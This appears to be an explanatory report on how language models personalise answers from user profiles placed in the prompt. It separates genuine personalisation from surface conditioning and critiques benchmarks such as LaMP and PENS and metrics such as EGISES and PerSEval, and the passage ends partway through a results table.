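# Genuine personalisation and surface conditioning in language models that adapt from the prompt

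## What does it mean for a language model to personalise from its prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it one word fragment at a time. To try to get an answer that suits a particular person better than a generic one would, someone can add information about that person to the prompt, such as emails they have written, articles they have read, ratings they have given, or a paragraph about their tastes. This information is the *user profile*. Chat assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all personalise in roughly this way in 2026.

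Adding a user's profile to the prompt can change a model's answer in two ways. The model may identify what sets this user apart from other people and use it in the answer, which is genuine personalisation. Or the answer may change only because the profile added new topics, keywords and formats to the prompt, which is *surface conditioning*. A single answer is often not enough to tell which of the two happened.

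### Learning without training

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which fragment of text comes next. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose a prompt contains two restaurant reviews, one followed by the word "positive" and the other by "negative", and then a third review with nothing after it. A capable model will usually supply the right word. The examples have no effect on a later prompt that doesn't include them, because the weights haven't changed.

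*Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2024) credits Brown and colleagues' 2020 work on GPT-3 with first drawing attention to in-context learning. It treats personalisation as a special case, *in-context personalisation learning* (ICPL), in which the prompt holds one user's history and the target is the text this user wants, called the user's *expected output*. In experiments, the expected output is usually something the user really wrote, chose or approved.

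*Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shi et al., 2024) points out that ordinary in-context examples demonstrate a mapping, such as review to label, which the model can apply directly to the next item. Personalising from a user profile is harder because the profile gives less direct guidance. Given thirty headlines that someone clicked on, for example, the model has to infer a preference from them and then apply it to the summary of a new article, because the headlines contain no rule for summarising it.

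In symbols, the model produces an output $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, P_u; \theta)$$

where $x$ is the task, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $P_u = \{(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots\}$ is the profile of user $u$, a list of past inputs and the outputs that the user produced or approved. Two users who bring the same task share $x$ and $\theta$. Apart from randomness in generation, any difference between their answers must come from $P_u$.

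### How a profile gets into the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the user's history into the prompt. Patel and colleagues did this with reading histories, the sequence of articles a person had clicked or skipped. Their basic prompt used 1,200 tokens (the fragments in which models process text) for the history and 2,500 for the article to summarise. Other versions added two earlier articles with the user's own summaries of them.

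Pasting fails once the history outgrows the prompt. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, a set of personalisation tests that recurs throughout this field, dealt with profiles of several hundred articles, while the small model in most of their experiments accepted only 512 tokens. Their answer was retrieval, which picks a few items from the history for each new task:

$$\bar{x} = \phi_p\big(x,\; R(\phi_q(x), P_u, k)\big)$$

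First, $\phi_q$ turns the new task into a search query. $R$ then fetches the $k$ best-matching items from the user's profile, and $\phi_p$ combines the task and those items into the final prompt $\bar{x}$. Salemi and colleagues compared several retrieval methods. BM25 ranks items by the words they share with the query, and Contriever, a neural network, ranks them by similarity of meaning. Two simpler methods selected the most recent items or a random few.

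BM25 and Contriever retrieve items that resemble the task. This adds on-topic text to the prompt as well as information about the person, and either could improve the score.

A profile can also be a written summary. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) used one language model to summarise the user's data and another to work from both the summary and retrieved items. The method was intended for voice assistants, and the retrieval model Contriever was far too slow for them, at 10 to 30 seconds per request. A profile can also simply record past choices, such as the tag a user gave a film or the star rating they gave with a review.

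The main alternative to personalising from the prompt is to train something for each user, whether a full copy of the model, a small add-on to its weights, or a vector of numbers that represents the person. Salemi and colleagues rejected a separately trained model per user as too expensive, because a service with millions of users would have to store and run millions of variants. They did train a shared model to use profiles, but in one version of their tests no user from the training data reappeared at test time, so the model could adapt to a new person only through the prompt. The shared model improved on its no-profile scores by an average of 23.5% across the tasks, while a larger model without this training improved by 12.2%. History in the prompt evidently helps, but these averages don't show why.

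### Memory in chat assistants

Commercial assistants build the profile themselves. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the history only when relevant context is likely to improve a response. The first version of the memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of notes, mostly things the user had asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that a background process now reads across many conversations and keeps an updated summary of them.

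Claude works similarly. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory divided into topics, which the user can read and edit, and a separate retrieval-based search over old chats. Neither company publishes the exact prompt that results. The developers of OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, describe their system more explicitly. The agent keeps notes, including user preferences, in plain text files, and the software loads those files into the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the user's first message) at the start of every conversation.

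OpenAI illustrates the effect of ChatGPT's memory with pairs of answers. When asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory proposes Marina Bay, Chinatown and a choice of gardens or beach. With memory, it plans the trip around a wildlife park and a night safari, schedules breaks from the heat, and specifies that the hotel must have strong air conditioning. All of these details match what the user had said while planning earlier trips. OpenAI chose these examples, and each compares answers with and without memory for the same user, so they don't show how the answers would differ for another user.

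OpenAI's test scores have a similar limit. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figure for "preference adherence" as 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% a year earlier. OpenAI's example is a user who has said they are vegetarian and later asks for meal ideas. Following such an explicit statement is useful but requires very little inference about the person.

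Errors of inference are harder to notice. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that Gemini, the company's assistant, might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and conclude that the user loves golf, when in fact the user doesn't care for golf and is there because of their son. The photos are real evidence about the user, but golf is the wrong thing to personalise on, even though it appears in them most often.

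### Alice and Bob

Later work keeps returning to an example that Vansh and colleagues introduced in 2023. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024) sets it in the war between Israel and Hamas. Alice has mostly been reading about the distress of civilians, while Bob has been following the fighting at the front. Both come across an article that covers both subjects, and each wants a summary instead of the full text.

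Suppose the article reports that shelling has cut off a town's water and that troops have taken a ridge nearby. In passing, it mentions a visit by the prime minister, a protest in the capital, troops regrouping beside an empty school, and engineers "battling" to repair a pump. Suppose also that the word "school" appears throughout Alice's reading history, and "battle" throughout Bob's. Four models might then behave as follows.

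| Model | Summary for Alice | Summary for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Troops take ridge as shelling cuts off town's water | Troops take ridge as shelling cuts off town's water |
| Different but wrong | Prime minister visits region | Protesters march in capital |
| Echoes the history | Troops regroup beside school | Engineers battle to repair pump |
| Right for each reader | Shelling cuts off town's water | Troops take ridge outside town |

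Conventional scoring overrates a model that treats everyone alike. Researchers usually grade a summary by its overlap with a reference text, and Dasgupta and colleagues observe that a merged summary contains everything that two readers, Alice and Bob, each wanted. It therefore scores perfectly on coverage for both, even though each has to read through the other's news.

Dasgupta and colleagues also describe a model that writes one reader a summary about the prime minister and another a summary about protests. Its output changes with the reader, but neither summary suits the reader it was written for. A test that only checks whether outputs vary between users will pass this model.

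The echoing model, which is not part of their account, is the plainest case of surface conditioning. It matches words from the history to words in the article, and so gives Alice the military story and Bob the civilian one. This example exaggerates the fault to make it visible. In most real articles, the word "school" probably does appear near the civilian news, so a model that only matched words would often give Alice a good summary. Alice and Bob are an easy test because their interests differ by topic. Two readers who follow the same topic but want different things from it would be a much harder one.

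The last model is what Dasgupta and colleagues call an oracle, which gives each reader the summary that reader expected. Checking a real model against that standard requires finding out what actual readers expect.

### PENS and LaMP

In *PENS*, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft recruited 103 college students, all native English speakers. The students first looked through 1,000 news headlines and marked at least 50 that interested them, which gave the researchers a reading history for each student. They then wrote the headline they would prefer for each of 200 other articles, seeing only the body text. Professional editors removed headlines that were inaccurate, too short or too long, leaving more than 20,000.

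The researchers gave each article to about four students on average, so PENS records what several people wanted from the same text, as with Alice and Bob. Its much larger training set comes from the logs of 445,765 Microsoft News users, who clicked but wrote nothing.

The test set has weaknesses. The expected outputs are headlines, though later studies often call them summaries. A student who ticks 50 items from a list has not followed a war for months, as Alice has. A headline reflects a person's writing style as well as their interests, but the first stage recorded only interests. It is unclear how far anyone could predict these headlines from the ticked items, even in principle.

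LaMP takes its material from things people had already done. It has seven tasks, each with its own kind of profile.

| Task | Profile | Output to predict | Average items per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Papers the user wrote | Which of two papers the user cites | 91 |
| Film tagging | Films and the user's tags | One of 15 tags | 159 |
| Product rating | Reviews and star ratings | Stars for a new review | 188 |
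| News headline | Articles and their headlines | Headline for a new article | 287 |
| Scholarly title | Abstracts and titles | Title for a new abstract | 90 |
| Email subject | Emails and subject lines | Subject line for a new email | 81 |
| Tweet paraphrase | Tweets | A tweet in the user's style | 18 |

In the first version of LaMP, from April 2023, the second task was news categorisation, which meant predicting the category of a journalist's HuffPost article from their earlier articles and those articles' categories. Film tagging later replaced it, so "LaMP-2" can mean either task. Many studies leave out the email task, whose data are private. The other six tasks are still in use. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a current open model, on them with the model's weights frozen and at most 20 retrieved records per user.

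The tasks differ a good deal in how much they depend on the user. A news article's category depends largely on its subject. A product review's star rating is usually clear from its text, and Salemi and colleagues' trained model was off by only 0.275 stars on average without a profile. The best use of the user's history reduced that error to 0.236. The profile made a larger difference in the citation task, where the model picked the right paper 51.8% of the time without one, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 75.4% of the time with one. The wrong option usually came from a co-author's reference list, so the two candidates would often be close in subject. Even so, a model could do well by matching the topics of the user's papers to one of the candidates.

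LaMP also scores each test item against one user's output. It can show that Alice's history brought a model closer to what she wrote, but it doesn't include what Bob would have written about the same thing.

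## What would count as genuine personalisation?

Genuine personalisation has several requirements, and a model can meet one without meeting the next. The table lists six in order, using the earlier article about the shelled town and the captured ridge as an example. Each row describes a model that meets all the earlier requirements but fails the one in that row.

| Requirement | A model that fails it |
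|---|---|
| The output depends on the profile | Writes the same summary with or without a reading history |
| It depends on whose profile it is | Copies the general style of the headlines in the history, and would do the same with any other reader's |
| Differences in output track differences in what users want | Gives morning readers the military news and evening readers the civilian news |
| Each output is right for its user | Gives Alice the prime minister's visit and Bob the protest |
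| The adaptation carries over to cases where surface cues point elsewhere | Gives Alice whatever appears near the word "school", which is usually the civilian news |
| The profile stays out of the answer when it is irrelevant | Brings up the water shortage when Alice asks how high the ridge is |

### Any profile, or this person's?

Comparing answers with and without a profile, as in OpenAI's Singapore example, tests only the first requirement. *Less Is Personal* points out that a profile can help simply because its items are useful worked examples. For instance, ten headlines by any journalist show a model roughly how long a headline should be. To find out whether the journalist's identity matters, a tester has to substitute another journalist's headlines.

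*Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images as well as text, puts both comparisons into one formula:

$$C(y) = \alpha\big(s^{+}(y) - s^{-}(y)\big) + \beta\big(s^{+}(y) - s^{0}(y)\big)$$

Here $s^{+}(y)$ is the model's score for the answer $y$ given the user's own profile, $s^{-}(y)$ is its score given another user's profile, and $s^{0}(y)$ is its score given no profile. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each comparison counts. If the profile helps only as a set of worked examples, $s^{+}$ will be well above $s^{0}$ but about equal to $s^{-}$.

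The choice of the other user matters, because a random stranger will usually have read about different topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using LaMP's old news-categorisation task and a trained add-on that passed compressed histories to a frozen model. Accuracy fell when they replaced a user's history with a random stranger's. They then reduced each history to six category labels, with no article text, and the accuracy gap between the user's own labels and a stranger's was still 86% as large as the original gap. Most of the apparent sensitivity to the person could therefore have been sensitivity to the topic. A better test uses a *matched replacement*, another person's history on similar topics.

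### Different, and right

A model can respond to the individual but to the wrong thing about them. The model that goes by reading hours would often pass even a test with matched replacements, since another reader of civilian news may well read at a different time of day. To catch it, a tester has to compare pairs of users and check that their summaries are similar when they want the same thing and different when they don't.

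The model that writes about the prime minister and the protest can pass this comparison too, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that responsiveness of this kind is compatible with low accuracy. In the other direction there is a partial guarantee. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the summaries that Alice and Bob want, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the ones they get, and $\sigma$ a measure of distance between texts that obeys the triangle inequality (going via a third point is never shorter than going direct). Then

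$$\big|\sigma(s_A, s_B) - \sigma(u_A, u_B)\big| \;\le\; \sigma(s_A, u_A) + \sigma(s_B, u_B)$$

An accuracy score is evidence of personalisation only when the errors are smaller than the differences between users. If each summary is within 0.1 of what its reader wanted, the distance between the two summaries is within 0.2 of the distance between what the two readers wanted. With no error the distances match, so a model that is perfectly accurate for everyone is also responsive. But if what Alice wants and what Bob wants are only 0.2 apart, a single summary halfway between could be within 0.1 of both, and a model that gave it to both would look accurate while ignoring the difference between them.

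Adapting an answer can also make it worse. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator with no information about the user preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When given the user's true profile, the evaluator still preferred that answer in 54.8%. Giving it a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of this drop. The other 43% therefore didn't depend on the profile matching the user, so evaluators need to be tested with wrong profiles as much as the models they evaluate do.

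### When the cue and the reason come apart

A model can give the right answer in every ordinary case while relying on the wrong feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means a longer wait. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that recommends family doctors would match every past choice but fail the patient when the choice is between a communicative specialist and a brusque family doctor. The benchmark uses this pattern throughout, giving examples that fit two explanations and then questions where the explanations lead to different answers.

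It isn't obvious that a model should always pass such a test. If every doctor the patient chose was both communicative and in family medicine, the choices alone don't show which quality mattered. The longer waits are some evidence, and so is general knowledge of what patients care about, but a few patients do want a family doctor. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the choice that follows the deeper value is not always the reasonable prediction. The test is fair only where the history, or background knowledge about people, favours one explanation.

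### When the profile should make no difference

Some requests should get the same answer whoever asks. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) treats a request as non-personalisable if, for instance, it has a single correct answer or asks for a direct translation. In other cases, facts about the user should affect the answer to different degrees. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts remembered facts by whether the model should ignore them, let them support the answer, or let them dominate it. A user's liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may be relevant to a dinner order, while being vegetarian always matters to the order. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes "baiting" questions, which look related to something known about the user but are about something else.

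A model can also be wrong to act on a genuine preference in a particular situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. Its selectivity score is the rate at which a model uses the preference when it fits, minus the rate when it doesn't. A model that always or never uses the preference scores zero.

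The test covered eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Seven of them scored between 51 and 65 out of 100 when choosing from four ready-made replies. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and used the preference in both in 71% to 92% of pairs.

In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee, but has just enough credit on a wristband to buy coffee from the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the sensible reply from the list, which was to have the urn coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop later.

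These rates leave out answers that covered both possibilities, though a user might have been happy with some of those answers. The verdicts also come from the benchmark's builders and a model judge instead of the users, and a real coffee purist might well have skipped the urn. Still, the gap between choosing and writing is large, and nearly all of the errors that would explain it come from using the preference too much.

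Stronger claims have to meet more of the six requirements. A company that claims only that memory improves its model's answers has to show that the answers suit the users who get them, and that memory doesn't affect answers when it shouldn't. If it also claims that the model has learned how each user differs from others, it needs to test the model with matched replacements and on cases where the surface cues are misleading.

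### Weak and strong ICPL

Patel and colleagues give two formal definitions of in-context personalisation learning, which cover part of this list. Both assume a *contrastive prompt*, one that shows the model the profiles of two or more users side by side, though the conditions make equal sense for users in separate prompts. Let $u_j$ and $u_k$ be the summaries that users $j$ and $k$ expect for the same article, and $s_j$ and $s_k$ the summaries that the model writes for them. Two expected summaries count as indistinguishable if their distance is at most $\tau_U$, and two generated ones if their distance is at most $\tau_S$. A model has weak ICPL if, for every pair of users,

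$$\sigma(u_j, u_k) \le \tau_U \iff \sigma(s_j, s_k) \le \tau_S$$

It has strong ICPL if it also satisfies

$$\sigma(u_j, u_k) > \tau_U \iff \sigma(s_j, s_k) > \tau_S$$

The published formulas compare $s_j$ with itself, which must be a misprint, because that distance is always zero. Weak ICPL means that two users get indistinguishable summaries if and only if they expect indistinguishable summaries. Strong ICPL adds the same condition for distinguishable summaries.

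The added condition is redundant. Write $A$ for "the users expect indistinguishable summaries" and $B$ for "the model gives them indistinguishable summaries". A distance is either within its threshold or above it, so the second condition is "not $A$ if and only if not $B$". This follows from "$A$ if and only if $B$", which means that $A$ and $B$ are both true or both false, so their negations also agree. Every model with weak ICPL therefore has strong ICPL. The same redundancy occurs in the weak and strong forms of "insensitivity to subjectivity", the older definitions by Vansh and colleagues on which these are modelled.

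The names suggest that the authors had a one-directional condition in mind, and the repair is simple:

$$\text{Weak: } A \Rightarrow B \qquad\qquad \text{Strong: } A \Rightarrow B \ \text{ and }\ \neg A \Rightarrow \neg B$$

Under the repaired weak form, users who want similar things get similar outputs. The strong form adds that users who want different things get different outputs. Any two users must fall into one of four cases:

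| Users want | Users get | Weak or strong, as published | Weak, repaired | Strong, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Similar | Different | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Different | Similar | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Different | Different | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A model that gives every user the same summary passes the repaired weak form, because $B$ is always true and "if $A$ then $B$" can't fail. Weak ICPL, once repaired, only rules out differences that nobody asked for, and a model can satisfy it without meeting even the first requirement in the list. The repaired strong form is equivalent to what Patel and colleagues published under either name. It is a coarse version of the requirement that differences in output track differences in what users want, because it treats a pair of users just over the threshold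 the same as a pair with nothing in common. The model that writes about the prime minister and the protest can still pass it.

The slip doesn't affect their experiments, which measure responsiveness with a graded score called EGISES and don't use the thresholds. In those experiments, 15 of the 17 models did worse on at least one of the richer prompts.

### Isn't all of it conditioning?

A sceptic might say that the contrast between genuine personalisation and surface conditioning is empty, and that we call conditioning "genuine" only when it happens to produce a good result. On this view, a language model uses a profile only to compute the probability of the next token. Patel and colleagues themselves describe in-context learning as prediction "using the prompt's conditioning only". The model computes $p(y \mid x, P_u; \theta)$ whether Alice's summary depends on the word "school" or on her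 concern for civilians.

The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. *Surface* conditioning is one kind of conditioning, and what sets it apart is the features of the profile that the output depends on. Let $w(P_u)$ be the frequencies of words in a profile and $d(P_u)$ what the profile reveals about the user's interests. Two models might then work as follows:

$$p_1(y \mid x, P_u) = f\big(x, w(P_u)\big) \qquad\qquad p_2(y \mid x, P_u) = g\big(x, d(P_u)\big)$$

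Both models condition on the profile and nothing else about the user, but they respond differently when someone edits it. Suppose a tester rewrites Alice's history so that the same reports of civilian distress never use the word "school". The first model's summary may change, but the second's should not. If the tester instead gives Alice a history about school football, keeping every word frequency as close as possible to the original, the second model's summary should change and the first's should hardly change. The sceptic's description doesn't predict either result, since it fits both models equally well.

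*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this pattern of inference the "Redescription Fallacy", in which critics conclude that a system couldn't have some capacity merely because its operations can also be described less abstractly, for example as next-token prediction. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) answers the same objection to a different experiment. It replies that next-token prediction explains the mechanism, but not why the output varied with what the experimenters manipulated, or why it varied differently across three models.

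*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a similar distinction within conditioning. It separates recognising a familiar task, such as sentiment classification, from learning a new mapping from the examples. One of its tests replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. A model can't recognise what these symbols mean, so it can do well only by learning how the inputs and labels are paired.

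The sceptic has a point that the features don't separate cleanly. Alice's interest in civilians *is* an interest in a topic, and it shows up in the words she reads. An intervention can show that a summary depends on topic, but we need to know more about Alice to tell whether the topic reflects something important about her or just one week's news. Interventions also test only the features that an experimenter thought of and managed to vary separately.

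### What the tests leave open inside the model

Two models could pass all of these tests in different ways. One might form a compact internal description of Alice as it processed her history, and use that description for any article. The other might have no such description and compare each new article with the raw history. If the two always gave the same answers, we could not tell them apart by changing the prompt. Both would count as personalising, because the requirements concern what the output depends on.

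Researchers look for internal descriptions of the user with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something about the user from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has such a description. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, with no language model involved, reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probe results can't establish whether the model represents its user.

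Other results suggest that probes often pick up wording. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that written user profiles form well-separated groups in a model's activations, but that these groups follow the language of the profiles rather than the genres the users reviewed. A probe for a user's main genre was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common genre was right 53.0% of the time.

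Changing the activations directly gives stronger evidence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with activation patching. Researchers run a model once with information about the user's identity and once with neutral text, then copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second and measure the effect on the output.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, and learned to compress the activations behind the answers into 128 numbers. They then altered those numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size, though it also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. Similar edits changed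 a film recommendation while the prompt stayed the same.

This shows that some small models can carry information about a user in a form that affects their answers, but not that they rely on it when a real history changes their output. Testing for that reliance means disabling part of the model and checking whether the personalisation goes away. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and ranks them by how much each contributes to output that fits the user. But a head that carries only the topic of the history could also rank highly, so experiments inside the model need matched replacements just as much as experiments on its answers do.

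## How is responsiveness to differences between users measured?

Measuring responsiveness means comparing how much two users' summaries differ with how much they should differ. The usual scores for generated text don't do this, because they compare one output with one reference text.

### What overlap scores miss

ROUGE, the best-known family of these scores, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. *Recall* is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, and *precision* is its length divided by the length of the output. The *F-score* is the harmonic mean of the two.

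Suppose Alice wants the headline "Shelling cuts off town's water" and Bob wants "Troops take ridge outside town". A model that does not adapt to its readers could give both of them "Troops take ridge outside town as shelling cuts off town's water". This headline contains both of theirs in full, so its recall is 1 for each reader. Its precision is 5/11, because five of its eleven words match each reader's headline, and its F-score is 0.63.

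Another model gives Alice the headline "Residents lose water after shelling". She would probably be satisfied with it, but the longest sequence it shares with her expected headline is a single word, so its F-score is 0.2. ROUGE-L therefore scores the merged headline higher than one written for Alice in different words.

Dasgupta and colleagues are mistaken that a merged summary also gets a perfect F-score, since the F-score counts precision too. They are right that precision has the opposite weakness. A summary containing only what Alice and Bob both want would have perfect precision but leave out most of what each was looking for.

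### From two distances to a score

Vansh and colleagues introduced EGISES in 2023 to measure responsiveness to differences between users, which overlap scores do not measure. It requires an article for which at least two readers have written the headline they want, and a model's headline for each of those readers. For two readers, Alice and Bob, EGISES takes the distance between the headlines they wrote, $\sigma(u_A, u_B)$, and the distance between the headlines the model gave them, $\sigma(s_A, s_B)$, and divides the smaller by the larger.

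In a simplified example that leaves out the full formula's weights, the expected headlines are 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distance between the model's two headlines | Ratio | EGISES (1 minus the ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same headline for both) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last row shows that a model also loses marks when its headlines differ more than the readers wanted. The row above it shows a perfect score, which a model can get with two wrong headlines as long as they are 0.6 apart. It could even give Alice the headline that Bob wanted, and vice versa.

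With more readers, the calculation compares each reader with all the others and takes the average. Let $n$ be the number of readers who wrote a headline for the article. The score for reader $j$ is

$$\text{DEGRESS}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\min(X_{jk}, Y_{jk}) + \epsilon}{\max(X_{jk}, Y_{jk}) + \epsilon}$$

where $X_{jk} = a_{jk}\,\sigma(u_j, u_k)$ is a weighted distance between expected headlines, $Y_{jk} = b_{jk}\,\sigma(s_j, s_k)$ is a weighted distance between the model's headlines, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Averaging over readers and then over articles gives the model's DEGRESS, short for degree of responsiveness. EGISES is 1 minus DEGRESS, so lower is better.

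The weights bring in the source article $d$:

$$a_{jk} = \frac{\exp\big(\sigma(u_j, u_k)/\sigma(u_j, d)\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(\sigma(u_j, u_l)/\sigma(u_j, d)\big)}$$

and $b_{jk}$ is the same expression with the model's headlines in place of the expected ones. A pair of headlines gets more weight when they are far apart relative to their distance from the article. With only two readers, and no comparison of a reader with themselves, both weights are exactly 1, and the table above needs no correction.

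With three readers, the weights affect the score and can lower it even when every difference between readers is correct. Suppose Alice's expected headline is 0.6 from Bob's, 0.3 from a third reader's and 0.8 from the article. A model reproduces the first two distances exactly, but its headline for Alice is only 0.5 from the article. The two sets of weights then differ, and Alice's DEGRESS drops from 1 to 0.89. A headline that stays closer to the article's wording than the reader's own headline does would score lower for this reason.

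### Does each reader count against themselves?

As published, the sum runs over all $n$ readers, including the case where $k$ and $j$ are the same person. The distance from any headline to itself is 0, so this term is $\epsilon/\epsilon$, or 1, whatever the model does. In the two-reader example, including this term would raise a DEGRESS of 0.1 to 0.55, the average of 0.1 and 1.

PENS, the headline dataset described earlier, has about four expected headlines per article. If self-comparisons counted, about a quarter of the comparisons would be automatically perfect, and no model could have an EGISES above roughly 0.75. But Dasgupta and colleagues report values as high as 0.989, so they must have left self-comparisons out, and the printed formula is not quite the one they used. The README for *PerSEval experiments*, the code repository of their research group, KDM-LAB, lists the commands for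 computing these scores but has no note on this discrepancy. Anyone implementing EGISES from the published formula will get scores that look much better than the published ones unless they skip the case $k = j$ and divide by $n - 1$.

### Responsive and wrong

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a responsive model can be inaccurate by treating texts as points in a space. In a two-dimensional example, the article is at the centre of a circle of radius 0.5, and Alice's and Bob's expected headlines are on the circle, 0.6 apart. The example starts with a perfect model, whose headlines are at those same two points.

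If we rotate the model's two headlines around the article by the same angle and leave the expected headlines where they are, the model's headlines stay 0.6 apart and 0.5 from the article. DEGRESS uses no other information about them, so it remains at 1. But each headline moves away from the one its reader wanted. After half a turn, the two are on opposite sides of the circle, at a distance of 1, which is the largest possible error.

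The proof has to assume that the rotated texts exist, but real headlines don't cover every point on a circle. In practice, one pair of wrong headlines the right distance apart, such as those about the prime minister and the protest, is enough to score well on EGISES. EGISES therefore can't be a complete measure of personalisation, although a model that scores badly on it is failing to respond to differences between its readers.

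### Putting accuracy back

Vansh and colleagues had also proposed P-Accuracy, which starts from an accuracy score and subtracts a penalty for low responsiveness:

$$\text{P-Acc} = \text{Acc} - \alpha \cdot f(\beta \cdot \text{EGISES})$$

Here $f$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dasgupta and colleagues object that an accurate but unresponsive model can tie with a responsive but inaccurate one, and that the result can be negative.

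The penalty also varies too little. With the published settings, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a perfectly responsive model loses 0.25 and a completely unresponsive one loses 0.37. The ranking therefore depends mostly on accuracy. Measured with ROUGE-L, one tested model has an EGISES of 0.986, close to the worst possible, and a P-Accuracy of 0.376. Another has a far better EGISES of 0.324, but its P-Accuracy is only slightly higher, at 0.412.

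PerSEval, their own measure, starts from responsiveness and multiplies it by a factor that falls as accuracy gets worse. Good accuracy can't raise the score above DEGRESS. Let $e_j = \sigma(s_j, u_j)$ be the error for reader $j$, $e^*$ the smallest error for any reader of the article, and $\bar{e}$ the average. With the published settings, the two penalties are

$$\text{ADP} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^4\exp\left(-10\,\dfrac{e^*}{1 - e^* + \epsilon}\right)} \qquad \text{ACP}_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^4\exp\left(-10\,\dfrac{e_j - e^*}{\bar{e} - e^* + \epsilon}\right)}$$

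and the score is

$$\text{PerSEval}_j = \text{DEGRESS}_j \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + 10^3\exp\big(-10^{1.7}(\text{ADP} + \text{ACP}_j)\big)}\right)$$

ADP is large when even the best headline for the article is far from what its reader wanted. ACP is meant to detect models that serve one reader well and the others badly, by comparing each reader's error with the lowest and average errors.

PerSEval does detect the model that mixes up Alice and Bob, because both errors are then 0.6 and the factor in brackets is practically 0. But the penalties are very steep. The reader with the smallest error keeps 96% of their DEGRESS if that error is 0.40, but only 0.2% if it is 0.45.

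ACP has a more serious flaw, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the errors, however small they are. Suppose a model's error is 0.01 for Alice and 0.02 for Bob, which is nearly perfect. Bob's error exceeds the best by twice as much as the average does, so his ACP is almost 1 and his PerSEval almost 0. Averaged over the two readers, this model scores about 0.5. A model with an error of 0.3 for both readers gets almost no penalty and, if its headlines are the right distance apart, scores nearly 1, so the formula ranks the much less accurate model first. This flaw may also help explain why PerSEval scores on PENS are so low.

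### Ten summarisers on PENS

Dasgupta and colleagues calculated the scores for ten models that Vansh and colleagues had tested earlier. Five were built to write personalised headlines. They turn a user's reading history into a vector, which either sets the starting state of the part of the model that writes the headline (type 1) or adjusts how much weight that part gives each word of the article (type 2).

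The other five are general summarisers that can't use a reading history. To get a different output for each reader, the researchers used that reader's own expected headline as the article's title. A summariser could do well just by copying the title.

They repeated the tests with seven measures of distance, two of which appear in the table. One is based on ROUGE-L. The other, InfoLM, hides each word of a text in turn, has a language model predict the missing word, and compares the averaged predictions for two texts.

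| Model | Information about the reader | EGISES, ROUGE-L (lower is better) | EGISES, InfoLM (lower is better) | PerSEval, InfoLM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird-Pegasus | Expected headline | 0.324 | 0.330 | 0.195 |
| SimCLS | Expected headline | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| BRIO | Expected headline | 0.480 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
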